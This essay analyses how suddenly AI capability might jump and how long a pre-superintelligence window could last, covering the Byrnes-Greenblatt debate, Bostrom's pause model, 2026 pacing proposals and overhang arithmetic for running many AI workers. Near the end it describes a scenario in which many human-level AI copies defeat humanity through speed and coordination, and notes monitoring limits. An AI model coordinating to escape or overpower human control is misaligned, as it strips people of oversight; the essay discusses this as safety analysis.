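The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed answer, in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*. It doesn't assume that language models will reach superintelligence. Greenblatt expects any new method to be weak and inefficient at first, so companies would run it in huge data centres and perhaps combine it with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. If so, people would have some warning and time to prepare.

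Greenblatt also argues that a simple method need not be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting to that point took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability.

Greenblatt measures that range in standard deviations, which describe how widely players differ in ability. A skilled Go player is perhaps 2 standard deviations above the average, and a strongly superhuman program is about 7.5 above it. Each tenfold increase in computation improved AlphaZero by 2 to 4 standard deviations, so Greenblatt estimates that going from the first level to the second took 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, at the point where it matches top humans, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5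 would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

How long this would delay anyone depends on how much hardware the first human-level system needs. If it needs a giant data centre, no company can quickly multiply its hardware by 40,000. If it needs ten chips, as Byrnes expects, 400,000 chips would be enough, and the largest companies already have that many. Byrnes and Greenblatt therefore disagree mainly about how efficient the method will be when it first works. Byrnes says he can't think of anything that could hold it back for long after it has become impressive. Greenblatt answers that it might at first need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing this gap would take a while.

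Byrnes replied in part that he doubted developers could make the transition smoother by mixing in imitation. He thought that repeating what another person said in the same situation, without understanding it, would probably get in the way of learning. He added that a mixture no better than a language model wouldn't count against his claim, which covers only the period after the new method does something that language models can't. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were decent but which a new approach soon overtook. Greenblatt thought this comparison supported the opposite view, because it suggests that language models will first automate a good deal of human work. The new method would then beat the best humans over a year or two using vast amounts of computing power, which is very different from a small team doing so with a few chips.

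Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes that are each useful, the brain's method may consist of many separate innovations, perhaps 20. Someone who had found only half of them would then have a mediocre AI. A reply compared this to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes added that a half-finished brain might be useful to an animal and still do nothing that a language model can't.

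Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to an extreme version, in which a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100 chips goes from something unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any better-equipped group. Byrnes allows up to two years for that transition, so this estimate doesn't cover the whole scenario. Greenblatt put the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress at about 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent at any time before extreme superintelligence. Greenblatt thought that people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility. At 10 or 20 percent, it would be well worth having some people prepare for such an advance, but unwise to plan only for that.

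### How quickly a new method becomes efficient

In February 2026 Byrnes returned to the argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Greenblatt's wasteful stage will be brief if researchers usually bring a new method close to its best possible efficiency quickly, and long if efficiency comes from thousands of small discoveries over many years.

The usual figures seem to favour Greenblatt. One well-known estimate is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. Byrnes thinks this is mostly an artefact of how people measure it. He finds that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer itself and the correct settings for training it, added up to less than a factor of ten between 2018 and 2026. Much of his evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025). *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress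 in AI* tested past innovations and found that most made little difference. Most of the gains came from a few innovations whose advantage grows as models get bigger. This can make one old idea look like years of steady progress. Suppose the transformer's advantage over its predecessor was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. The usual method would count this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

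Byrnes calls this weak evidence about a future method, and says that he has never trained a language model. Estimates also vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the computation needed to match an ability that leading models already have will fall about 20-fold in the next year, with a likely range from 2-fold to 200-fold. The estimates differ partly because matching an existing ability is easier than reaching it first. Byrnes also counts better training data separately, because the method he expects wouldn't rely on such data.

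The finding about scale doesn't clearly help him either. If the best innovations show most of their advantage in very large models, a new method might look unimportant in small experiments, as he predicts, but it might also need a large data centre to become dangerous. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

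### What 2026 did to his view of language models

Byrnes's 2025 claim that language models were, and would remain, ordinary productivity aids, like a programmer's editor, now looks wrong. By mid-2026 AI agents were putting in more working time than people in OpenAI's research organization, and the agents that Chen and colleagues tested had beaten experienced researchers at devising ways to fix alignment failures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

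Byrnes had already changed his view a little by the February interview. He said he should never have predicted that language models would "plateau", since a system can keep improving in some ways and stay weak in others, as chess programs do. He also said that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would probably have underestimated what language models can do.

Byrnes still denies that language models can build up new knowledge without limit. People invented language, science and the modern economy over thousands of years with no outside teacher, and he thinks millions of language models sealed in a box for just as long would not. Most of a model's knowledge is in its parameters, which normally stay fixed after training, and anything it works out later has to fit into the limited text it can process at once. He allows that a model might come up with a major new mathematical concept, but doubts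 that it could then spend months building further ideas on it.

Alignment theory needs this ability if Cotra is right that it will take three or four leaps, each building on the last. If Byrnes is right about the limitation, language models might manage the first leap and get stuck on the later ones. But a few leaps are far less progress than thousands of years of civilization, so models could fail in the sealed box and still be good enough to develop the theory.

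Byrnes's critics think the limitation is already being overcome. A commenter on his *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* accused him of defining continual learning too narrowly and pointed to rapid progress in 2026, including the company Sakana's work on quickly updating a model from a document. Byrnes thinks language models can't keep retraining on their own conclusions for long, because they would lock in their mistakes and get worse. If someone did make it work by keeping whatever ideas led to good results, he would expect the models to gradually become more ruthless.

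He also thinks that training by reward has added less than people suppose. In the interview he cited a paper which found that when a reward-trained model gets a problem right, the model it was trained from can usually get it right too if given a thousand tries. Picking the best of a thousand attempts takes only about 10 bits of information, whereas imitation supplies hundreds or thousands. He warned that papers from outside the AI companies may miss the companies' best methods. He defended this view later in 2026 in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One commenter replied that even if models get their basic concepts from imitation, reward may still shape them to an uncertain degree. That would make it less reassuring that the models began by imitating humans.

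### If he is wrong about language models

If language models reach superintelligence, the jump Byrnes describes would come too late to matter. His case for early theory would then have to rest on the general points in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, such as that changing people's minds takes years.

If language models instead become good researchers and then discover the better method themselves, most of the scenario still holds. The cortex is still evidence that such a method exists, and if only a little work separates it from superintelligence, the jump would be fast whether humans or AIs discover it. The discovery might also come sooner than Byrnes expects, because small experiments with clear scores are the kind of research AI is best at, and a company could run thousands of them at once.

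But in this case capable language models would arrive before the new method was discovered, and they could use that time to help with the alignment theory that Byrnes assigns to people. Nobody could tell how long they would have. A company that follows a steady trend can at least estimate how much time it has left, but a discovery could come in ten years or next week, and in someone else's laboratory. Whoever does the theory would have to plan for the discovery coming in any month, and if it came early, the only theory available might be what people had worked out before the language models arrived.

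## The case for keeping the window open by decision

A company that has trained an AI able to do alignment research could set it to work on that research and put off training anything stronger. The length of the window would then depend partly on the company's decision, even though nobody can choose when a discovery comes.

A pause also gives alignment theory time to catch up with capability research, because only the theory advances while the pause lasts. If 20 years of theory remain at the human pace, AI would have to work 240 times as fast as humans to finish in a one-month window, but only 24 times as fast if the window were nine months longer. Over the ten or twenty years that Cotra would prefer for the whole transition, AI would at most have to double the human pace.

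### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long such a pause should last. In his model, the pace of safety research depends on whether AGI is technically ready to deploy, which happens roughly when it arrives. Before then, research makes moderate progress because researchers don't have the systems that matter most. Afterwards, they can run the real system in confinement, find out how it fails, change it and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", until the easy improvements run out.

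In his third scenario, AGI is five years away, and until then safety work reduces the probability that launching the AI kills everyone by 5 percent a year. During the burst, the rate of reduction is 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 percent for one year. It then returns to 5 percent for five years before dropping to 2 percent.

The rates apply to whatever risk remains, so t years of work at a yearly rate g multiply the risk by (1 − g)^t. The burst, which is 16 months of work with the real system, multiplies it by 0.3^0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.52. Without the system, at 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

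The first two columns below are Bostrom's, and the other two follow from his rates.

| Risk if launched today | Best pause after arrival | Risk at arrival | Risk after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 15.5% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 38.7% | 20.2% |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 61.9% | 30.9% |

In the 50 percent case the pause ends exactly when the burst does. Another year of work would lower the risk by only about one percentage point, while about 2.5 percent of people would die of ordinary causes. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and he expects superintelligence to prevent most such deaths.

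Bostrom's pauses are this short, even when launching carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, partly because he considers only people who are already alive (a version of what philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint). He assumes that a successful launch would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, they would live longer on average by launching unless the risk exceeded 97 percent.

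From an impersonal standpoint, everyone who might live later also counts, so extinction is a much greater loss than the deaths during a delay. Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work, but cites his 2003 paper, in which he found that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they make extinction less likely. People who care about future generations should therefore want longer pauses than his, provided the extra time still reduces the risk.

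The pauses also depend on how dangerous waiting is. If ordinary death rates fell to the 1,400-year level before the launch, the best pause in the 50 percent case would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. If death rates doubled, the pause in the 20 percent case would shrink from 9.4 months to 3.6 months.

In another version, the planner doesn't know the risk but learns about it from repeated safety tests. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In the third scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

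### What a jump would take away

If AI goes from unimpressive to uncontrollable within days, researchers can't study the real system in confinement. In the 50 percent case, the risk would then be about 39 percent instead of 20 percent. Researchers would need the extra 13 years of work at the slow rate to make up the difference beforehand. A two-week window at the fastest rate in the model would only lower a risk of 20 percent to about 19 percent.

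This matters because Bostrom also finds reasons to hurry. If the planner could choose when AGI arrives as well as how long to pause, the best course in the 50 percent case would be to skip the five slow years and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26 percent instead of 20, but the launch would come five years sooner. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a numerical argument for letting theory wait, but it only works if the pause happens. If a jump in capabilities prevents the pause, the risk is 50 percent for someone who hurried, compared with 39 percent for someone who did the five years of early work.

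The model can't establish that there will be a burst, because all eight of Bostrom's scenarios assume the same one. The forum version of the paper opens with advice not to fixate on the specific numbers. The burst may also include little theory. Bostrom's examples are mostly tests and adjustments of a working system, and he puts fundamental alignment research in the last phase, at 2 percent a year. All the pauses in the table end before that phase begins. Someone who thinks an AI can't be safe until the theory is finished would reject the assumption that other work can halve the risk.

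### The limits proposed in 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that, before they reach this point, companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His reason is similar to Bostrom's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

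In November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Public agencies or licensed outside testers could also block a model's training or release. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely.

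Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during that time, which gives alignment a two-week head start. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

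The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the slowdown Dario Amodei is offering is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days at most, and less if older models continue the capability research during them. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, about as long as Bostrom's burst. The proposed law could therefore make a real difference if progress still comes in separate generations by then. If the whole jump happens within one generation, there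 is only one wait, and 90 days at Bostrom's fastest rate would lower a risk of 20 percent to about 15 percent.

OpenAI published a different plan on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before crossing one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

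Such limits suit a fast takeoff better than a fixed number of days, because they apply however quickly AI reaches them. Amodei has also suggested something similar. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes checkpoints at certain levels of capability, which a model could not pass without evidence that it is safe.

But such limits depend on measuring the right thing. Diario TI reports that Pachocki admits perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore use an elicitation overhang to get a much more capable system without changing its perplexity. Perplexity might also be useless for measuring the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which wouldn't learn mainly by predicting text. Diario TI adds that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen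 if one didn't.

### The advice to build AI sooner

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the value of a long window. They think the way to get one is to build powerful AI soon, before too much unused hardware accumulates. Altman made this argument in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state it as strongly as possible, though its authors don't fully accept it.

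The post granted that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, but argued that a slow takeoff is less likely after a long wait. If companies already use most of the suitable chips for their largest models, they can't suddenly multiply the scale of training, so capability rises only as fast as they can add hardware. The post also argued that companies could more easily agree to slow down while there were few of them, all Western and most worried about the risks. So it might be worth giving up some time now for more time during takeoff, when researchers can experiment on very powerful systems.

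Whether this is a good trade depends on how much time rushing gains later for the time it gives up now, and on how much more valuable the later time is. One commenter guessed that rushing gives up six months now for three months later, so it is worthwhile only if a later month is worth more than twice as much as a present one. Another guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. If both guesses are right, rushing gains five times as much research value as it loses. But the guesses cover alignment research as a whole, and a month of takeoff is worth less to a theorist who needs a series of ideas than to someone who needs a system to test.

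Others objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. One commenter responded by imagining two worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and rushing cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is only tricky, and rushing raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 percent with rushing and 3 percent without. These numbers are invented, and they favor rushing because they assume that extra time is almost useless in the first world. If not rushing left enough time to finish the theory, and this raised the chance of survival in that world above 45 percent, not rushing would be better.

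The same reasoning produces an objection to pauses. If a government bans large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the ban ends, companies can use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once. Bostrom includes this in a long list of ways a pause could backfire. In the worst case he describes, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, at which point no government could control it.

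This objection is much stronger against long pauses than against short ones. If the stock of suitable chips doubled every year, for example, it would be 1.7 times as large after 9.4 months, about 2.5 times as large after 1.3 years, and about a thousand times as large after ten years. So the pauses Bostrom recommends would create only a small hardware overhang, at a stage when time is most valuable. A longer pause could also cover chip production. A commenter on the post about short timelines thought that hardware would be easier to slow down than software, because chips depend on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries.

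### Yudkowsky and Soares on hardware overhang

Yudkowsky and Soares completely reject the advice to hurry. Their reply is *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They argue that using up the spare hardware wouldn't keep progress gradual. Suppose the first very capable AI needs a large share of the world's computing power. It might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and soon the same resources could run a thousand AIs that are smarter and much faster than people. Efficiency could improve a lot, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. Or the AI might take far more computing power to train than to run, so the hardware that trained it could run a great many copies as soon as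 training ended.

These points are persuasive because they don't depend on anyone having left chips idle. How many AIs a given stock of hardware can support depends on the algorithms, and building AI sooner doesn't rule out a better algorithm. If Byrnes is right that about ten chips would be enough, companies long ago passed the point where building AI sooner could have prevented an overhang. The electricity comparison is weaker evidence, because it shows that far more efficient thinking is physically possible but not that an early AI could quickly work out how to achieve it.

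Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a steady supply of smarter AIs would teach people how to align them. Developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers want. Growing more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve that problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares call the advice to do so practically a non sequitur. They also refer to Soares's argument that alignment needs serial work.

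That judgement is too harsh on alignment research in general. Chen and colleagues' agents fixed failures by training real models and testing the results, which nobody could have done before the models existed. The judgement is stronger when applied to theory, because testing a more capable model may not help a theorist who has the wrong definition.

They also accuse Altman of using the argument as an excuse. In 2023 he gave the shortage of spare hardware as a reason to move fast, and then he rushed to build far more hardware. His motives don't affect whether the argument is sound, but his conduct affects one of its premises, that the supply of chips would grow slowly enough to hold AI back.

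### What a pause would need

A pause requires somebody to know when to stop. Companies that train language models in generations can at least test each one, and an automatic wait means they don't have to make a difficult decision in an emergency. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. In Byrnes's scenario, the more likely problem is that nobody raises an alarm, because the new method looks irrelevant until very late.

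The company that stops also needs a lead over its competitors, or an agreement with them. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its own lead, because no new authority has to enforce the pause and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that present leads are a few months. A lead of 3.6 months would cover only the first part of his burst, which removes about 30 percent of the risk. The whole burst takes 16 months and removes about 48 percent.

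To wait that long, the leading companies would have to stop together. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay on the reaction to Amodei's September proposal, Alberto judges that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to take advantage of a slowdown. If so, an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would cover most of the danger for a while. Altman supported Amodei's call, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month. OpenAI cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason to have common standards. Amodei points out that some kinds of cooperation would need the government's help because of competition law.

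The governments were less willing. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". In his November essay, Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than an agreement to stop. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that Amodei considers a general halt unlikely soon, because it would be hard to verify and a country might cheat.

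Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead over China is larger than Dario Amodei suggests and that the risk of China getting ahead is manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound everyone who matters. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to a pause mainly because others would cheat or because it would delay AI's benefits.

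Inspectors can verify that everyone has stopped only if dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Bostrom imagines the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that the biggest AI centres are idle. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but they can't search every building that might contain ten chips. If the dangerous method needs only ten chips, a ban on large training runs would stop the development of language models that might have helped with alignment theory, but not a small team about to discover that method.

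## Whether spare computing power could cause a jump

When a company finishes training an AI, it can use the same chips to run it. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a great many copies of the first very capable AI to be running almost immediately. If those copies can do AI research, the company can set them to work on a successor right away, and the time left to prepare for that successor starts running out.

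### The arithmetic of copies

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

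Suppose a cluster of chips trains a model with N parameters on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. Each day it performs

6N × 30 trillion ÷ 100 = 1.8 trillion × N operations.

At 2N operations per token, the same cluster can then generate 900 billion tokens a day. A worker producing 10 tokens a second around the clock generates 864,000 a day, so the cluster can run about a million workers.

The size of the model cancels out, because training a bigger model in the same time takes a bigger cluster. Ten tokens a second is also close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts at about 380 words a minute, or a little over 8 tokens a second.

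devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, got a similar answer by starting from the chips. Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on about 24,000 H100s, and each of these can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the finished model. At 40 tokens a second per copy, that makes 1.2 million copies. Some estimates are far higher. *Scaling inference* quotes Holden Karnofsky's claim that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year each. A million workers for 100 days is only about 270,000 worker-years, so Karnofsky must have assumed that training costs about a thousand times more, relative to running one copy, than in the example above.

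Even a million AI workers would far outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI counts about 10,000 employees across those companies, many of whom aren't researchers. *Counting AGIs* argues that AI workers should speed up progress substantially once they outnumber the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have driven it so far, though it adds that progress might stall at around human level.

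### What the estimate leaves out

Chips are less efficient at running models than at training them. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch its parameters from memory for each one, so they spend much of their time waiting. Serving many users at once reduces the waiting but doesn't eliminate it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers get 15 to 35 percent of a chip's theoretical speed in ordinary training, and less in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model. The gap may be narrowing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

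An AI agent doing research also has to keep a lot of material in view, which takes memory and computation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request included 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each included 128,000. This 40-fold drop is probably too pessimistic for a research agent, because the estimate assumes that every request is processed from scratch, while an agent can keep what it has already read in memory.

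The number of tokens in a day's work is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work would take between 800,000 and 8 million tokens. The 864,000 tokens used by the worker in the example are near the low end of that range.

The opposite of a hardware overhang is also possible, because the first AI able to do research might need to reason at enormous length to do it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a system needs 100 times as much computation per task, its makers can run only 1 percent as many copies. Such an AI might even cost more than the people it could replace, in which case safety researchers could study it before it had much effect on the world.

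Evidence from 2026 is mixed. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment cost far less than the people they outperformed, but they worked on small models, and their results could be scored quickly and clearly. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Those are list prices, which probably exceed what the computing costs OpenAI, but $7,000 a day is more than most companies pay a researcher.

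Changing one assumption at a time, apart from the combined case, gives these numbers:

| Assumption | Workers |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1,040,000 |
| Training takes nine months instead of 100 days | 380,000 |
| Chips run models a third as efficiently as they train them | 350,000 |
| A day's work takes 8 million tokens | 110,000 |
| Both of the previous two | 38,000 |
| Each task takes 100 times as much reasoning | 10,000 |

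Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and it expects the leading companies to reach that limit around 2027.

### Chips freed by the end of training

The example includes only the cluster that did the final training run. Companies have many more chips than that, but most are already in use for other work. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 12 and 23 percent at two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data.

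If a 100-day training run used a tenth of a year's research computing, it would occupy a little over a third of the research chips while it lasted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers. On these figures, the end of training would free less than a fifth of the company's chips. Using the rest as well could make the workforce five or six times larger, but the company would have to cancel experiments and turn customers away.

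A company probably wouldn't use almost all its chips for AI researchers' thinking, because the researchers also need chips for experiments. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company at the end of 2027 runs about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 percent of its computing power, while experiments take 35 percent. Alignment theory needs few experiments, so a company that put theory first could use almost all its chips for thinking.

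The workforce also won't start from zero, because the company will already be running older models on many of the same chips. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every human workday, and Epoch AI found that its researchers' use of agents, measured by price, was doubling roughly every month. If this growth continues, much of the increase in the number of agents will come before the new model arrives. The amount of human direction agents need could still drop suddenly, since people can supervise only so many agents at once and a model that could work alone would remove that limit.

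### Chips that were idle or doing something else

Unused hardware could also build up before advanced AI arrives, but in 2026 there is little sign of that. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only 3.4-fold. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. When OpenAI restricted its most advanced models in August, researchers soon found other uses for most of the chips.

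A company could get more computing power by outbidding people who use chips for less valuable work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers used less than half of them. Many of the other chips did jobs such as choosing what people see on Instagram. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so it could have increased its supply only about ninefold even if it had rented every AI chip in the world.

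It couldn't have done that in a week, since other companies own the chips and have their own customers. Companies do rent out large blocks of chips, though. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of what Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025.

The boom in spending has opposite effects on these two sources of hardware. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. As the leading companies buy and rent more, they leave less for anyone to divert later. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, expand a third faster than the total each year, and have about 80 percent within five years. By then,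 neither could gain much by outbidding everyone else. This weakens the case for building AI sooner to avoid an overhang, because the leading companies are using up the spare chips anyway. A long pause could still let the stock build up again.

Spending enlarges the other source of spare computing power, the training cluster, which can run AI workers once training ends. But the number of workers grows more slowly than the cluster's computing power. Suppose a company uses 100 times as much computing power to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text, in the same number of days. Each worker then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the cluster supports only ten times as many workers.

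The world's supply of chips also limits how many AI agents could run at once. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones.

All this assumes that the first AI researcher needs a large cluster. If Byrnes is right that ten chips will be enough to train one, then at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 170,000 times the computing power required, regardless of how much of it was being used for language models.

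### What more copies can and cannot do

A million copies of a model have the same parameters, so they have the same knowledge and gaps. If a problem requires an idea the model can't come up with, running more copies may not help. Running many copies helps most when there is a reliable way to pick out a good answer, which alignment theory usually lacks.

devrandom still expects a million human-level AIs to add up to a "collective superintelligence", Bostrom's term for a group whose combined abilities far exceed those of any existing one. Identical copies should be able to cooperate unusually well, and an improvement to one can go to all of them. But a group can outperform every existing organization and still get stuck where each of its members does. For work that has to be done in sequence, devrandom looks to faster chips instead, and cites one that ran a fairly small model at 300 tokens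 a second. That is about 36 times the human speed in Epoch AI's estimate.

A company can also run fewer workers and let each one think for longer. As a rule of thumb, Forethought treats a tenfold increase in the computation a model uses on a task as equivalent to about a fivefold increase in its training. So 10,000 workers that each reason 100 times as long might perform like a model trained with 25 times as much computation. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a 25-fold increase equals about two years of growth. The gain is largest for problems with checkable answers, and many techniques stop helping after a certain point. Models in 2026 already reason at length, so companies have used up part of this gain.

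Spare hardware can also make the copies better if the company uses it for more training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by searching through many possible moves before each turn, then training its network to predict the results of the search. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. How fast a system can improve this way depends on the training method as well as the number of chips.

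Copies of a human-level AI could still end the window without becoming more intelligent. In a scenario that *Scaling inference* takes from Karnofsky, many human-level AIs defeat humanity because they think faster and coordinate better. People could then lose control before superintelligence exists, because a company ran too many copies of an AI it couldn't trust.

If the AI is trustworthy, the company can also use the hardware to run more safety researchers. One percent of a million AI workers is 10,000, about as many people as all the leading AI companies employ. If the company keeps the shares fixed, extra chips expand capability research and safety research in the same proportion. Which benefits more depends on how easily the work can be split among many workers, and alignment theory may be hard to split. Copies of the same model also provide little check on one another, since a fault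 in one is likely to be in all of them.

### Getting more out of a trained model

Closing an elicitation overhang can improve every copy of a model at once. *Inference Inflection*, a digest of AI news, reports that an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 73.7 to 89.5 percent on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, with no change to the model. A system called HALO analysed records of the agent's runs and used them to patch the agent's software.

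That removes 60 percent of the failures, which matters a lot for long jobs. If a project consists of ten such tasks and fails when any one fails, the chance of finishing it rises from about 5 percent to 33 percent, assuming the failures are independent. An agent that needed constant help could then often work alone. However, this is a second-hand report of one test, and a system that learns from its mistakes on a test may partly be learning the test itself.

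Companies constantly look for such improvements because customers pay for better agents. The overhang is therefore probably largest just after a model finishes training, when nobody has had much time to experiment with it. This is also when the chips used for training become available.

### How large a jump each could cause

Spare chips are the most plausible source of a sudden change in the amount of research. Within days of the first AI worker's arrival, a company could run between 10,000 and a million of them, or several times more if it gave up other uses of its chips. If research divided perfectly among them, the high end would equal a hundred times the present staff of the leading companies. The workers would be no more capable than the first one, except for what they gained by thinking for longer.

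At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have multiplied its computing power by at most nine by outbidding other users, probably over months, and that factor is shrinking. It could have scaled up a new method that needed only ten chips by a factor of 170,000 on the hardware it already had. Changes to prompts and tools could take effect within days, but the AppWorld result is a gain in reliability on tasks the model could mostly do already, so it isn't evidence that a model of roughly human ability has hidden superintelligence.

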